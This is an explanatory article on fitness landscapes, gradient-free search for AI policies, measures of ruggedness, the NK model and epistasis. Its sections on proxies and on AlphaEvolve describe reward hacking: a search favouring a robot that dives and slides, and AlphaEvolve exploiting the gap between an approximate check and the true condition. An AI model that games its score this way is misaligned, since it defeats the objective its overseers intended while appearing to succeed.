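# Fitness landscapes and gradient-free search for AI policies

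## Policies, scores and gradient-free search

Gradient-free search trains an AI system by trial and selection. A program makes many variants of a candidate, runs and scores each one, and builds the next batch from those that did well. It needs only that score from the task. Most neural networks are instead trained with backpropagation, which calculates how a tiny change in each of the network's weights would change its error. The training program then shifts all the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Where backpropagation is available, it is very hard to beat. OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017), a blog post on one of the methods below, reports that in preliminary tests on recognising handwritten digits the method could be as much as 1,000 times slower than backpropagation. But a game or a robot simulator often returns only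 a total score at the end, with no formula to differentiate, which makes gradient-free search a serious option.

### Policy, proxy and intention

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. It is usually a neural network, so finding a good policy means finding good values for the network's weights. A typical network in OpenAI's 2017 experiments had about a million weights.

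A simulated two-legged robot has a policy that reads its joint positions and sets the force on each joint many times a second. An engineer wants the robot to walk upright across a room. That is hard to express as a number, so she measures how many metres the robot's body travels in twenty seconds. This distance is the score, which biologists call fitness and people in reinforcement learning call reward. It is also a proxy, because it stands in for the upright walking she wants.

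An intended policy does what the engineer wants, whatever its score. If the engineer wants a robot to walk carefully and scores policies by distance, a policy that walks carefully for 9 metres is intended. The search will still rank it below a policy that throws the robot forward so that it slides for 15 metres. This is reward hacking, in which the search raises the proxy (here, distance) in a way that fails or harms the objective behind it.

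### Fitness landscapes

A fitness landscape has three parts: a set of candidate solutions, a score for each, and a rule for which solutions are neighbours. In *Is perturbation an effective restart strategy?*, Aleti, Wallace and Wagner (2019) write these as a search space S, a function f that assigns each solution a value, and an operator N that assigns each solution the set of solutions the search can reach from it in one step. *Combinatorial Landscape Analysis for Dominating Set and Vertex Coloring* (2026) uses the same three parts but makes the neighbour links directed, so y can be a neighbour of x without x being a neighbour of y.

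A fitness landscape includes both the candidates' scores and the moves that determine which candidates are neighbours. A local optimum is a candidate that no neighbour outscores, so changing the available moves can create or destroy one even if every score stays the same.

Suppose the robot has a single setting, its stride, which runs from 0 to 7, and the eight settings carry it 2, 4, 6, 8, 9, 7, 5 and 3 metres. If a mutation moves the setting up or down by one, every starting point leads uphill to setting 4 and its 9 metres. If the setting is instead stored as three binary digits and a mutation flips one digit, setting 3 (011) becomes a local optimum. Its neighbours are 010, 001 and 111, which are settings 2, 1 and 7 and give only 6, 4 and 3 metres. Setting 4 (100) is three flips away, so a search that accepts only improvements will stop at setting 3 with 8 metres. Switching to Gray code,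 which numbers binary strings so that consecutive numbers always differ in one digit, removes this local optimum without changing the one-flip mutation, the task or the eight distances.

*Landscape encodings enhance optimization* (2011) gives the general version. An encoding maps a set of strings to the actual configurations. Giving the strings their own neighbour rule and scoring each one by the configuration it stands for creates a second landscape. If every configuration has at least one string, both landscapes describe the same optimisation problem. *Cover-Encodings of Fitness Landscapes* (2018) adds that, for a given encoding, search performance depends crucially on the set of moves. Both papers borrow the biological terms genotype, for what the search edits, and phenotype, for what the genotype stands for. For a robot, the search edits weights while the engineer cares about the gait,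 and quite different weights can produce the same gait.

Neighbours are harder to define for neural-network weights. The usual mutation adds Gaussian noise to every weight, which can in principle turn any weight vector into any other, so how close two vectors are as neighbours depends on how likely a mutation is to turn one into the other. The perturbation scale, sigma (σ), is the standard deviation of the noise on each weight, and it sets how far a typical variant lands from the original.

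The landscape idea comes from the American geneticist Sewall Wright. In 1932 he had to explain his mathematical theory of evolution to general biologists at a congress in Ithaca, New York, and he did it with contour maps on which altitude stood for fitness. Beneath the map, as Dietrich and Skipper recount in *A Shifting Terrain* (2015), lay a network of gene combinations in which each link was a single genetic change. Wright put the number of combinations on the order of 10 to the power 1,000 and knew that a flat picture could only hint at a space with thousands of dimensions. (The French engineer Armand Janet had drawn a similar surface in 1895, upside down, with species settling into the valleys. It had almost no influence.)

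Wright had described the idea a year earlier in a letter to the statistician R. A. Fisher. He predicted a "very humpy" field, because genes that are harmful singly can work well in combination. Fisher doubted this, thinking that stable peaks would become rarer as the number of dimensions grew and that a single peak with ridges was more likely. The same question of whether there are many peaks or one arises for a network with a million weights.

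### Four kinds of search

A genetic algorithm (GA) keeps a population of candidates. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, used a deliberately simple one to train networks with over four million weights to play Atari games. Each generation of N policies goes as follows:

1. Run every policy and record its score.
2. Keep the top T as parents and discard the rest. This is truncation selection.
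3. Pick a parent at random, add Gaussian noise of scale σ to all its weights, and put the result in the next generation. Do this N − 1 times.
4. Fill the last place with an unmodified copy of the best policy, a practice known as elitism.

Game scores vary from run to run, so a mediocre policy can look like the best by luck. To guard against this, Such and colleagues ran each of the top ten policies in every generation for 30 more episodes and took the one with the highest average score as the elite. Unlike many GAs, theirs did not use crossover, which recombines the weights of two or more parents.

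An evolution strategy (ES), in the form that matters here, keeps one set of weights instead of a population of survivors. It samples noisy copies, scores them, and moves the central weights toward the noise that went with high scores and away from the noise that went with low ones. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind OpenAI's post, brought this method to deep networks. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, simplified it to fine-tune language models, and their update is

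θ ← θ + (α/N) × Σ Zₙεₙ

where θ is the vector of weights, α the learning rate, N the number of copies, εₙ the noise in copy n before scaling by σ, and Zₙ that copy's normalised score: its score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. (The 2017 update also divides by σ. The later one absorbs that factor into α.)

In this worked example of one update, the robot's policy has two weights, currently (0.50, −0.20), and σ = 0.1, α = 0.1 and N = 4. The distances are invented.

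| Noise ε | Weights tried | Distance | Z | Z × ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1.2, 0.3) | (0.62, −0.17) | 15 m | 1.67 | (2.0, 0.5) |
| (−0.6, 0.9) | (0.44, −0.11) | 9 m | −0.33 | (0.2, −0.3) |
| (0.3, −1.2) | (0.53, −0.32) | 9 m | −0.33 | (−0.1, 0.4) |
| (−0.9, −0.6) | (0.41, −0.26) | 7 m | −1.00 | (0.9, 0.6) |

The average distance is 10 metres and the standard deviation is 3. The last column adds up to (3.0, 1.2). Multiplying this sum by α/N, which is 0.025, gives a step of (0.075, 0.030), so the new weights are (0.575, −0.170).

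No robot has ever run with those weights. The worst of the four robots accounts for half the change in the second weight, because its low score pushes the weights away from its noise. A GA that kept only the top scorer would have taken that robot's weights, (0.62, −0.17), and mutated them. The distances are the only facts about the robots' behaviour that enter the sum, so the result would be the same if the 15-metre robot was the one that dived and slid.

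Such and colleagues class ES with the gradient-based methods because its weighted sum approximates a gradient from sampled scores. They reserve "truly gradient-free" for the GA. ES climbs the average score of the noisy copies, which can differ from the score of the central policy. People usually call ES gradient-free in the sense that it uses no backpropagation and no derivative of the task.

Both searches above use noise of the same size in every direction. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) also adapts the shape of the noise. *The Modular CMA-ES* (2026) describes the method as sampling from a Gaussian distribution and repeatedly adjusting its mean, overall step size and covariance matrix, so that the samples spread further along directions in which earlier steps succeeded. This helps when one weight needs tiny changes and another needs large ones, or when two weights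 have to move together. But with a million weights, the covariance matrix has about 500 billion distinct entries. Salimans and colleagues describe CMA-ES as successful on problems of low to medium dimension.

Population-based training is only partly gradient-free, because it tunes hyperparameters by selection and random change but trains the weights mostly with gradients. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that the gradient does not adjust. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), each member of a population is a network undergoing ordinary gradient training with its own hyperparameters. From time to time, a member with a poor score copies the weights and hyperparameters of a better one (the "exploit" step), perturbs the copied hyperparameters (the "explore" step), and resumes gradient training.

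Population-based training copies the members that currently perform best, and *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) argues that this greediness can hurt performance later in training. Its example is the learning rate, which good hand-tuned schedules often keep high for much of training before lowering it. Population-based training tends to perform worse than these schedules.

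In program evolution, the candidates are pieces of code, and a language model proposes the mutations. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tested one such system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, on 67 mathematical problems. The system shows some of the better programs to the language model, which writes altered versions. A fixed piece of code called an evaluator, normally supplied by the user, runs and scores each version, and the system uses the high-scoring versions to start the next round. A program that controlled a robot would be a policy in the same sense as a neural network that did so.

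AlphaEvolve changes the encoding by editing a program that generates a solution instead of editing the solution directly. Georgiev and colleagues give the example of searching for a graph on 50 points with as many links as possible but no triangles or four-cycles. An ordinary search adds or removes one link at a time and can get stuck on many graphs. They suggest that these graphs may not correspond to any simple program, so a search over programs could avoid them. In the mode they used most, the program is a search procedure, scored by the best object it finds within a time limit.

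The neighbours of a program are the programs the language model is likely to write next, so the prompt helps shape the landscape. In one finite geometry problem, AlphaEvolve failed to find a construction of the best known size. It found one after the researchers told it only that this size was possible, though the scoring had not changed. They also saw reward hacking, in the sense defined above, which they call a "cheating phenomenon". In practice they could check some conditions, such as a function being positive everywhere, only with a discrete approximation, and AlphaEvolve found candidates that exploited the difference between the approximation and the true condition.

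### Noise in the weights, noise in the actions

Policy-gradient reinforcement learning, the main rival to these methods, also works by trial, but it randomizes the actions rather than the weights. The policy outputs probabilities, the robot draws an action from them at every moment, and backpropagation through the network then makes the actions that preceded a good score more probable. ES draws its noise once, adds it to the weights, and leaves it there for the whole episode. OpenAI describes policy gradients as "guess and check" on actions and ES as "guess and check" on parameters. Because the noise is in the weights, the policy itself can be deterministic. Qiu and colleagues had their language models always pick the most probable next word, so every difference in score came from the weights.

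Perturbing a policy's weights lets the search sample different behaviours from those produced by adding noise to its actions. Independent noise in the actions can make an untrained robot jitter on the spot. A robot with perturbed weights deviates in a consistent way, such as leaning left at every step, which is more likely to take it somewhere. On a simulated humanoid, Salimans and colleagues saw ES find gaits such as walking sideways and backwards, which they never saw with TRPO, a policy-gradient method.

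"Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning" also gives a statistical reason to prefer noise in the weights for long tasks. A policy-gradient estimate adds up one random term per action, so its variance grows almost in proportion to the length of the episode, while the corresponding term for evolution strategies (ES) does not depend on length. The derivation assumes both methods explore about equally and each action is only weakly correlated with the final score. Practitioners can also shorten the effective episode by discounting later rewards, but this biases the estimate when actions have lasting effects.

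Adding noise to a policy's weights may not change its behaviour in a useful way. In some Atari games, randomly perturbed networks tended to take one fixed action whatever was on the screen, until Salimans and colleagues changed how the network normalises its inputs. OpenAI notes that in Montezuma's Revenge, an agent taking random actions occasionally picks up the first key, while one controlled by a random network is very unlikely to.

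### High, highest, intended

A "successful" search can mean one that reaches a high score, reaches the highest score, or finds a policy that behaves as intended. People often confuse these meanings.

The humanoid walkers show that a policy can score well without reaching the highest score or behaving as intended. The objective was to move forward, and ES produced walkers that scored well by doing so. Different runs ended in different gaits, which OpenAI attributes to different local optima, so there is little reason to think that any given run found the highest score available. Whether a sideways gait is intended depends on what the engineer wants the robot for, which the simulator doesn't represent. Walking sideways is fine if the robot only has to get across the room, but not if it has to see where it is going. Salimans and colleagues counted the odd gaits in favour of ES, as a sign of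 better exploration, which is reasonable as a judgement of how widely it searches.

A better search can even give a worse result. Suppose the diving robot's 15 metres is the highest score any policy can get. Then a weak search that stalls on a 9-metre walker returns an intended policy, while a strong search that escapes the stall does not. The landscape doesn't show which policies are intended, because it consists only of candidates, neighbours and scores. Predicting whether a search will end on an intended policy therefore also requires knowing something about where the intended policies lie on the landscape.

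## Ruggedness and how it is measured

A landscape is rugged when the score changes irregularly from one neighbour to the next. The robot's eight stride settings make a smooth landscape, because the distance rises steadily to 9 metres and then falls. If the same eight distances came in the order 6, 2, 9, 3, 8, 4, 7, 5, the landscape would be rugged. It would have four local optima, at 6, 9, 8 and 7 metres, and an uphill search could stop at any of them.

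Researchers define ruggedness in two ways. *Scientific discovery as a combinatorial optimisation problem* calls a landscape smooth if small moves bring small changes in score and large moves bring large ones, and rugged if distance and score are essentially uncorrelated. The review *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* defines ruggedness as the prevalence of local peaks and valleys. The definitions usually agree, but a landscape whose neighbouring points have closely correlated scores can still have an enormous number of peaks.

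Ruggedness is different from steepness. Multiplying every distance by ten makes the slopes ten times as steep but doesn't move the optima. Ruggedness is also different from flatness. If five settings in a row leave the robot standing still, the search has no direction to follow, but it also has no false summit to get stuck on. A smooth landscape can still be deceptive, meaning that higher scores lead away from the best or intended solution. For example, if distance increases steadily as a careful walk turns into a dive, the search will move toward the dive.

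Run-to-run noise in the score is hard to tell apart from ruggedness. Averaging each setting's score over many runs removes the noise but not the ruggedness. An engineer who measures each setting only once can easily mistake noise for a peak. *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes* (Li and Zhang, 2025) cites earlier work showing that random measurement errors make landscapes look more rugged than they are.

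### Kauffman's NK model

Stuart Kauffman proposed the NK model in the late 1980s to study evolution on landscapes whose ruggedness he could adjust. It works like this:

1. Take a string of N components, each either 0 or 1. Two strings are neighbours if they differ in one component.
2. For each component, choose K other components as its partners.
3. Give each component a table of random numbers between 0 and 1, with one number for every combination of its own state and its partners' states. Each table has 2^(K+1) entries.
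4. To score a string, look up each component's number and take the average of all N.

Suppose K is 1 and component A has component B as its partner. A's table might list a contribution of 0.3 when both are 0, 0.8 when only A is 1, 0.9 when only B is 1, and 0.1 when both are 1. Changing A from 0 to 1 then raises A's contribution if B is 0 and lowers it if B is 1. K sets how much the components interact in this way.

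The correlation between neighbours follows from the construction. Flipping a component replaces its own contribution with a fresh random number. It also replaces the contribution of every component that has it as a partner, and on average there are K of those. So about K + 1 of the N contributions change, and the rest stay as they were. Because the contributions are independent and equally variable, the correlation between two neighbours' scores is the share that stays the same:

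ρ = 1 − (K + 1)/N

With K = 0, each component has a best state regardless of the others, so there is one optimum and any series of improvements leads to it. With K = N − 1, a single flip changes every contribution, so the scores of a string and its N neighbours are independent random draws. The string is a local optimum if its score is the highest of these N + 1, which has probability 1/(N + 1). There are 2^N strings, so the expected number of local optima is 2^N/(N + 1), the formula that *Local Optima Networks* (2014) gives.

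For N = 20, which makes 1,048,576 strings, the figures are:

| K | Random numbers in the tables | Neighbour correlation | Expected local optima |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 4 | 640 | 0.75 | about 809, if partners form separate blocks |
| 19 | about 21 million | 0 | about 49,900 |

The middle row depends on an assumption about which components interact. *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes* (2015) describes a block scheme, in which components interact only within their own group. Twenty components with K = 4 make four blocks of five. Each block is a small, completely random landscape with 2^5/6, or about 5.33, local optima on average. The whole string is a local optimum only when all four blocks are, so it has an average of 5.33^4, or about 809, local optima.

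Other schemes have no such shortcut. *An analysis of NK and generalized NK landscapes* (2013) expresses the expected number of maxima as 2^N times the probability that a string outscores all N neighbours, but this relies on treating the scores as normally distributed and requires evaluating the probability numerically. The number also varies between landscapes with the same N and K, because their tables are drawn at random. One landscape with N = 16 and K = 5 in *Effect of group organization on the performance of cooperative processes* (2016) has 296 maxima. A completely random landscape of the same size would have about 3,855.

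Real problems can come close to the rugged extreme. *Rethinking Performance Analysis for Configurable Software Systems* (2024) treats a program's settings as a landscape with performance as the score, and reports a density of local optima comparable to an NK landscape with N = 20 and K = 19. (It puts that density at about 4.43%, slightly below the formula's 1 in 21, or 4.76%.) NK landscapes are also still useful as a test bed. In *Discovering new robust local search algorithms with neuro-evolution*, Amri Sakhri, Goëffon and colleagues (2025) evolved neural networks that decide which component of a string to flip next, and chose NK landscapes because they could set the size and ruggedness.

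### Four measures and their blind spots

Outside the NK model, an engineer has no given value of K and usually can't score every candidate, so she has to estimate ruggedness from a sample.

To measure **autocorrelation**, a searcher takes a random walk, starting at some candidate, moving repeatedly to a random neighbour, and recording each score. The autocorrelation at lag k is the correlation between each score and the one k steps later. Weinberger, who introduced the measure in 1990, summarised it as a correlation length, −1/ln ρ(1), which is longer for smoother landscapes. For an NK landscape with N = 20, this is 19.5 steps when K = 0 and 3.5 steps when K = 4. The formula assumes that the correlation decays exponentially. *Set-based Multiobjective Fitness Landscapes* (2012) notes that a random walk represents the landscape only if the landscape is statistically isotropic, meaning roughly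 that a walk looks the same wherever it starts. A robot's landscape probably isn't, since most policies make the robot fall over immediately and a few make it walk.

Autocorrelation is also a poor guide to the number of optima. An NK landscape with N = 20 and K = 0 has one optimum and a neighbour correlation of 0.95. A landscape with N = 1,000 and K = 4, with its partners in blocks of five, has more than 10 to the power 145 optima, yet its correlation is 0.995, which makes it look smoother. Turning a landscape upside down leaves its autocorrelation unchanged, so the measure cannot distinguish a landscape with one peak and many pits from one with one pit and many peaks.

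**Fitness-distance correlation** measures how candidates' scores vary with their distance from the best candidate. A strongly negative value means that scores rise as candidates get closer to the best one. The correlation is −0.98 for the robot's original stride settings and −0.03 for the shuffled ones. This measure is more directly relevant to search, but calculating it requires already knowing the best candidate, which is what the search is trying to find. It also reduces the landscape to one average trend, so it can miss a narrow ridge that leads to the top.

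**Entropic ruggedness** looks at the pattern of ups and downs along a walk. Each step becomes one of three symbols: up if the score rises by more than a threshold ε, down if it falls by more than ε, and flat otherwise. There are six ways for two successive symbols to differ. The measure is the entropy of these six pairs,

H(ε) = −Σ P(pq) log₆ P(pq), for p ≠ q

where P(pq) is the share of successive pairs in which symbol p comes before symbol q. It runs from 0 to 1, and researchers usually calculate it for several thresholds. With ε = 0, a walk straight along the original stride settings gives 0.17, and along the shuffled ones 0.39. The measure captures variety, which is not quite the same thing as ruggedness. A walk that alternates forever between 9 metres and 2 metres is about as jagged as a walk can be, yet it scores only 0.39, because two of the six pairs are the only ones that occur.

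**Local optima networks** keep more of the landscape's structure. Each node is a local optimum, and the links show how readily a search can pass from the neighbourhood of one to that of another. The network can show whether the optima funnel toward the best one or trap the search far from it. Building a full network takes a lot of computation. *A Study of NK Landscapes' Basins and Local Optima Networks* (2008) extracted networks from landscapes with N = 16 and N = 18, and the N = 18 landscapes each have 262,144 strings. For bigger problems researchers have to sample the optima, and the network then omits any optimum the sampling missed.

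### A test on neural networks

In *A Study of Fitness Landscapes for Neuroevolution*, Rodrigues, Silva and Vanneschi (2020) tested whether two of these measures track how hard a search turns out to be. They used convolutional networks, a common design for recognising images, and presented the work as the first use of landscape measures on neuroevolution, the evolution of neural networks.

Their search evolved each network's design, and ordinary gradient training set the weights. A candidate was a list of layers with some training settings, and its score was the network's error on the training images after eight passes through them. The four image sets showed handwritten digits, clothing, everyday objects and house numbers. The search used three kinds of mutation. Topology mutations added or removed a layer, parameter mutations changed the settings inside a layer, and learning mutations changed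 training settings such as the learning rate.

For each of the twelve combinations, Rodrigues and colleagues ran ten searches and ten separate walks of 30 steps. At each step of a walk, they generated three neighbours and moved to the best one instead of moving at random, to stay in the parts of the landscape that a search would visit. They called a landscape smooth if the autocorrelation was above 0.15, a threshold they took from work on fitness-distance correlation.

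Autocorrelation matched the search results reasonably well. With topology mutations, most searches on images of everyday objects and house numbers failed to improve steadily, and the median autocorrelation for both fell below the 0.15 threshold at lags of three and four steps. On images of clothing, all three kinds of mutation worked and the values stayed above the threshold. The match also broadly held when the same walks were scored on images the networks had not trained on.

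The entropy results are less convincing. This table sets the measured ruggedness beside the difficulty that Rodrigues and colleagues saw in the searches:

| Images | Learning mutations | Parameter mutations | Topology mutations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 0.29, easy | 0.45, easy | 0.43, harder |
| Clothing | 0.41, easy | 0.47, easy | 0.43, slightly harder |
| Everyday objects | 0.28, easy | 0.46, uncertain | 0.50, hard |
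| House numbers | 0.41, uncertain | 0.43, easy | 0.44, hard |

They concluded that the measure agreed with the searches, and the highest value in the table does belong to a hard case. But the order of the three values matches the order of difficulty only for everyday objects. For digits and clothing, parameter mutations are more rugged than topology mutations by this measure, though topology mutations were harder in the searches.

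The point of such a measure is to avoid running the search, but one walk required nearly half as much training as a search. A walk of 30 steps with three neighbours per step means training about 90 networks. One of the searches by Rodrigues and colleagues, with ten networks over 20 generations, trained about 200. They called the work a proof of concept and wanted larger samples, which seems right because they had only ten short walks and compared them with the search results by eye.

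More recent work tends to combine several measures. *Efficient, Few-shot Directed Evolution with Energy Rank Alignment* tests a method for designing proteins and uses four measures to explain why it did better on some protein landscapes than others: the share of local optima, the departure from additive effects, the amount of flatness and the accessibility of the best sequence. The explanation is plausible, but it was made after the results were known, and explaining results is much easier than predicting them.

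### One peak and 514 peaks

Suppose one string of 20 binary components scores 1 and all the others score 0. If an optimum must outscore every neighbour, this landscape has exactly one optimum, as does the smoothest NK landscape. But it is very hard to search, because the zeros provide no information about where the peak is. Even a search that never repeats a string needs about 524,000 tries on average.

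The usual measures of ruggedness work poorly on this flat landscape with a single peak. A random walk will almost certainly find only scores of zero. Its entropic ruggedness is then 0, the same as for a steady climb, and its autocorrelation is undefined because the scores never vary. Fitness-distance correlation is about −0.004, which correctly indicates that the scores offer no guidance, but calculating it requires knowing where the peak is. The number of optima rises from 1 to 1,048,556 if the definition allows ties, because almost every point on the plain then qualifies.

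The opposite case comes from biology. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) edited nine DNA letters in the gene for dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), an enzyme that the bacterium *E. coli* needs and that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. Nine letters with four options each make 262,144 variants. The team measured bacterial growth in the presence of the antibiotic for 99.7% of these variants, then analysed a connected region of 135,178.

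That region has 514 peaks, and 408 of them are less fit than the ordinary, unedited gene. Papkou and colleagues classed only 74 as high. Although most peaks are poor, 76.5% of the million uphill walks they simulated from random starting points ended on a high one, after 5.6 steps on average.

The peaks' basins of attraction explain this. A peak's basin is the set of variants from which an uphill path leads to it. A typical low peak can be reached from only 28 variants, while a typical high peak can be reached from about 94,000. The high peaks' basins also overlap heavily, and almost half of all variants have uphill paths to all 74 high peaks. Chance therefore largely determines which high peak a walk reaches, and walks from one starting point typically ended on about 30 different ones.

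Li and Zhang reanalysed the data and found that the DHFR region is much less rugged than its 514 peaks suggest, so the data don't show that ruggedness hardly matters. Papkou and colleagues had said that a completely random landscape would have a similar number of peaks. Each variant has up to 27 neighbours, so the chance of being a peak in a random landscape is 1 in 28, and they had applied this figure to the 18,029 variants with a working enzyme. But a working variant is more likely than average to outscore its neighbours, many of which don't work at all. When Li and Zhang shuffled the scores across the whole region, they got about 5,900 peaks, so the real landscape has only 8.7% as many. When they shuffled only the working variants, the real landscape had 34.6% as many peaks as the shuffled one.

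They then ran the same kind of simulation on five other measured landscapes and on the full set of DHFR variants. The share of walks that reached the top 14% of peaks ranged from 32.4% to 96.9%. Ruggedness strongly influenced this share in the artificial landscapes they generated, and the result for the DHFR region was no better than they would expect from an artificial landscape of similar size and ruggedness. *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, on proteins that control gene activity, reports a less favorable case in which only a minority of walks reached a high peak, though still almost three times as many as in shuffled versions of the landscapes.

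So the raw number of peaks is a bad measure of difficulty, but the number relative to a random landscape of the same size is informative. It is unclear how far this extends to a network with a million weights. Li and Zhang warn that their landscapes have few variable sites, and that peaks that are inaccessible in a few dimensions often become accessible in very many.

### Predicting difficulty in advance

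An engineer would like a measure that she can calculate cheaply, before running a search, and that works on any problem. In *A Note on Problem Difficulty Measures in Black-Box Optimization* (2007), He, Reeves, Witt and Yao proved that there is probably no such thing. They defined difficulty measures formally and considered both exact and approximate versions. For both, they showed that no predictive version can run in polynomial time on problems in general, unless certain widely used assumptions in complexity theory are wrong. (Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.)

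The isolated peak illustrates why. That landscape differs at only one string, out of more than a million, from a landscape in which every string scores 0. A measure based on 1,000 random samples has less than a 0.1% chance of including that string, and will otherwise give the same result for both landscapes. Having a formula for the score may not help either. If the score is 1 when a string satisfies a set of logical conditions and 0 when it doesn't, then deciding whether there is a peak is the satisfiability problem, and no known method solves that quickly in every case.

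This result applies to problems in general, so a measure could still work on a narrow family of them. K is such a measure for NK landscapes. On strings of nine sites with four options each, Li and Zhang found that the share of walks reaching the top 14% of peaks fell from 100% at K = 0, where there is only one peak, to 24.8% at K = 8. An engineer working on walking robots would have to find an equivalent of K for them and check it against searches she had already run on similar robots.

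## Epistasis: when the effect of one change depends on another

Biologists use the term epistasis when the effect of one change depends on which other changes are present. For example, a longer stride might help a robot that leans forward but topple one that stands upright. In an NK landscape, raising K increases this dependence by making each component's contribution to fitness depend on more of the other components.

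Measuring the epistasis between two changes takes four scores: f00 for the original policy, f10 with only the first change, f01 with only the second, and f11 with both. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) gives the usual formula, which is zero when the two effects simply add:

E = f11 + f00 − f10 − f01

Suppose the original robot scores 1. With a longer stride it scores 0.8, with a forward lean 0.7, and with both 1.5. If the losses of 0.2 and 0.3 added up, the robot with both changes would score 0.5. The epistasis is the difference between the actual score of 1.5 and this 0.5, which is 1.0.

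Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, distinguishes three types of epistasis. The robot above is the last row of this table, and the other rows change some of its scores:

| Type | f00 | f10 | f01 | f11 | E | Peaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Magnitude | 1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1 |
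| Sign | 1 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Reciprocal sign | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2 |

With magnitude epistasis, the first change helps with or without the second, but by a different amount. With sign epistasis, the first change lowers the score on its own (from 1 to 0.8) but raises it once the second is present (from 1.3 to 1.5). With reciprocal sign epistasis, each change hurts on its own but helps once the other is present. In that case, a search that makes one change at a time and accepts only improvements will never leave the original robot, although making both changes would raise its score by half.

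The reverse case, in which each change helps alone but the pair hurts, is also reciprocal sign epistasis. *Reciprocal Sign Epistasis between Frequently Experimentally Evolved Adaptive Mutations Causes a Rugged Fitness Landscape* (Kvitek and Sherlock, 2011) reports an example in evolving yeast. Mutations in the genes MTH1 and HXT6/HXT7 were each beneficial, but yeast with both was so much less fit that selection kept the mutations in separate lineages.

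The size of E doesn't determine the type of epistasis. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 5 also give an epistasis of 1.0, but both changes help in every case and there is one peak. E also depends on the scale of the score. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 have an epistasis of 2, but their logarithms have an epistasis of 0. Taking logarithms never changes which of two robots scores higher, so it doesn't change whether there is sign epistasis. A genetic algorithm that keeps the top T policies uses only their ranking, so it would keep the same policies on either scale.

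An engineer's choice of score can create epistasis. Suppose the robot walks at 1 metre per second, either change raises that to 2, and both together raise it to 3, so the effects on speed add. If the engineer scores the robot by how close it comes to 2 metres per second, either change alone puts it at a peak, and both together score the same as the original. *On the incongruence of genotype-phenotype and fitness landscapes* describes the same effect in biology, where selection for an intermediate value of a trait can create reciprocal sign epistasis that the trait itself does not have.

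### Why two peaks need reciprocal sign epistasis

Poelwijk and colleagues proved in 2011 that a landscape with more than one peak must contain reciprocal sign epistasis somewhere. Saona, Kondrashov and Khudiakova (2022), in *Relation Between the Number of Peaks and the Number of Reciprocal Sign Epistatic Interactions*, outline the argument, which goes roughly as follows for strings with no tied scores:

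1. Take two peaks and consider every path of single changes between them. Choose the path whose lowest point is highest, like a hiker looking for the best mountain pass.
2. The lowest point on that path has a higher string on each side. These two strings differ from each other by two changes, so there is exactly one other string that lies between them.
3. If that other string scored higher than the lowest point, the path could go through it instead and would have a higher pass. That contradicts the choice of path.
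4. So both of the strings in between score lower than the two on either side, which is reciprocal sign epistasis.

Saona and colleagues extended this result by showing that a landscape with n peaks has at least n − 1 instances of reciprocal sign epistasis. The bound is very loose. A random landscape of 20 binary components has about 49,900 peaks, so the bound guarantees only about that many instances. The landscape actually has more than 16 million, about a third of its 49.8 million squares of four strings.

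The converse is false, because a third change can provide a way round. Suppose the engineer can also widen the robot's stance:

| | Neither | Stride only | Lean only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal stance | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Wide stance | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The top row is unchanged and still has reciprocal sign epistasis. But the search can now widen the stance (1.1), lengthen the stride (1.2), lean forward (1.4) and return to a normal stance (1.5). Every step is an improvement, and the landscape has a single peak.

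In *Occurrences of Reciprocal Sign Epistasis in Single- and Multi-Peaked Theoretical Fitness Landscapes*, Riehl, Phillips and colleagues (2022) showed that a landscape can have a single peak even when most of its squares have reciprocal sign epistasis. In their construction, half the strings form an egg-box pattern, where each string scores either higher or lower than all its neighbours in that half. Flipping one particular component moves any of these strings into the other half, where every score is higher. The other half repeats the pattern on a smaller scale, so every string except the peak has a neighbour that scores higher. Their formula gives reciprocal sign epistasis in 81% of the squares for 20 components and 96% for 100.

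A landscape without reciprocal sign epistasis can still be hard to search. Kaznatcheev proved that some of these landscapes have one peak and a short uphill path to it from everywhere, yet a search that takes random uphill steps needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the cube root of the number of components.

The theorem also assumes that no two neighbours tie, which is false for many tasks. For example, if a robot scores 1 for reaching the door and 0 for everything else, many neighbouring policies tie. Ties can produce multiple peaks even when no two changes reverse each other's effect. If three binary settings score 1 when all are 0 or all are 1, and 0 otherwise, there are two peaks, but any path from one to the other includes at least one change with no effect between the step down and the step up. *Sign epistasis can be absent in multi-peaked landscapes with neutral mutations*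 shows that in such cases the theorem holds only if groups of changes count as single changes.

### K and the order of interaction

In the NK model, at most K + 1 components can interact at once, so the epistasis between two changes can depend on a third only when K is at least 2. The robot's landscape has this kind of dependence, since the epistasis between the two changes is 1.0 with a normal stance and 1.4 + 1.1 − 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.4 with a wide one. Kaznatcheev proved that on some landscapes with K = 2, every uphill path from certain starting points is exponentially long, though his result is about the worst landscapes, not typical ones.

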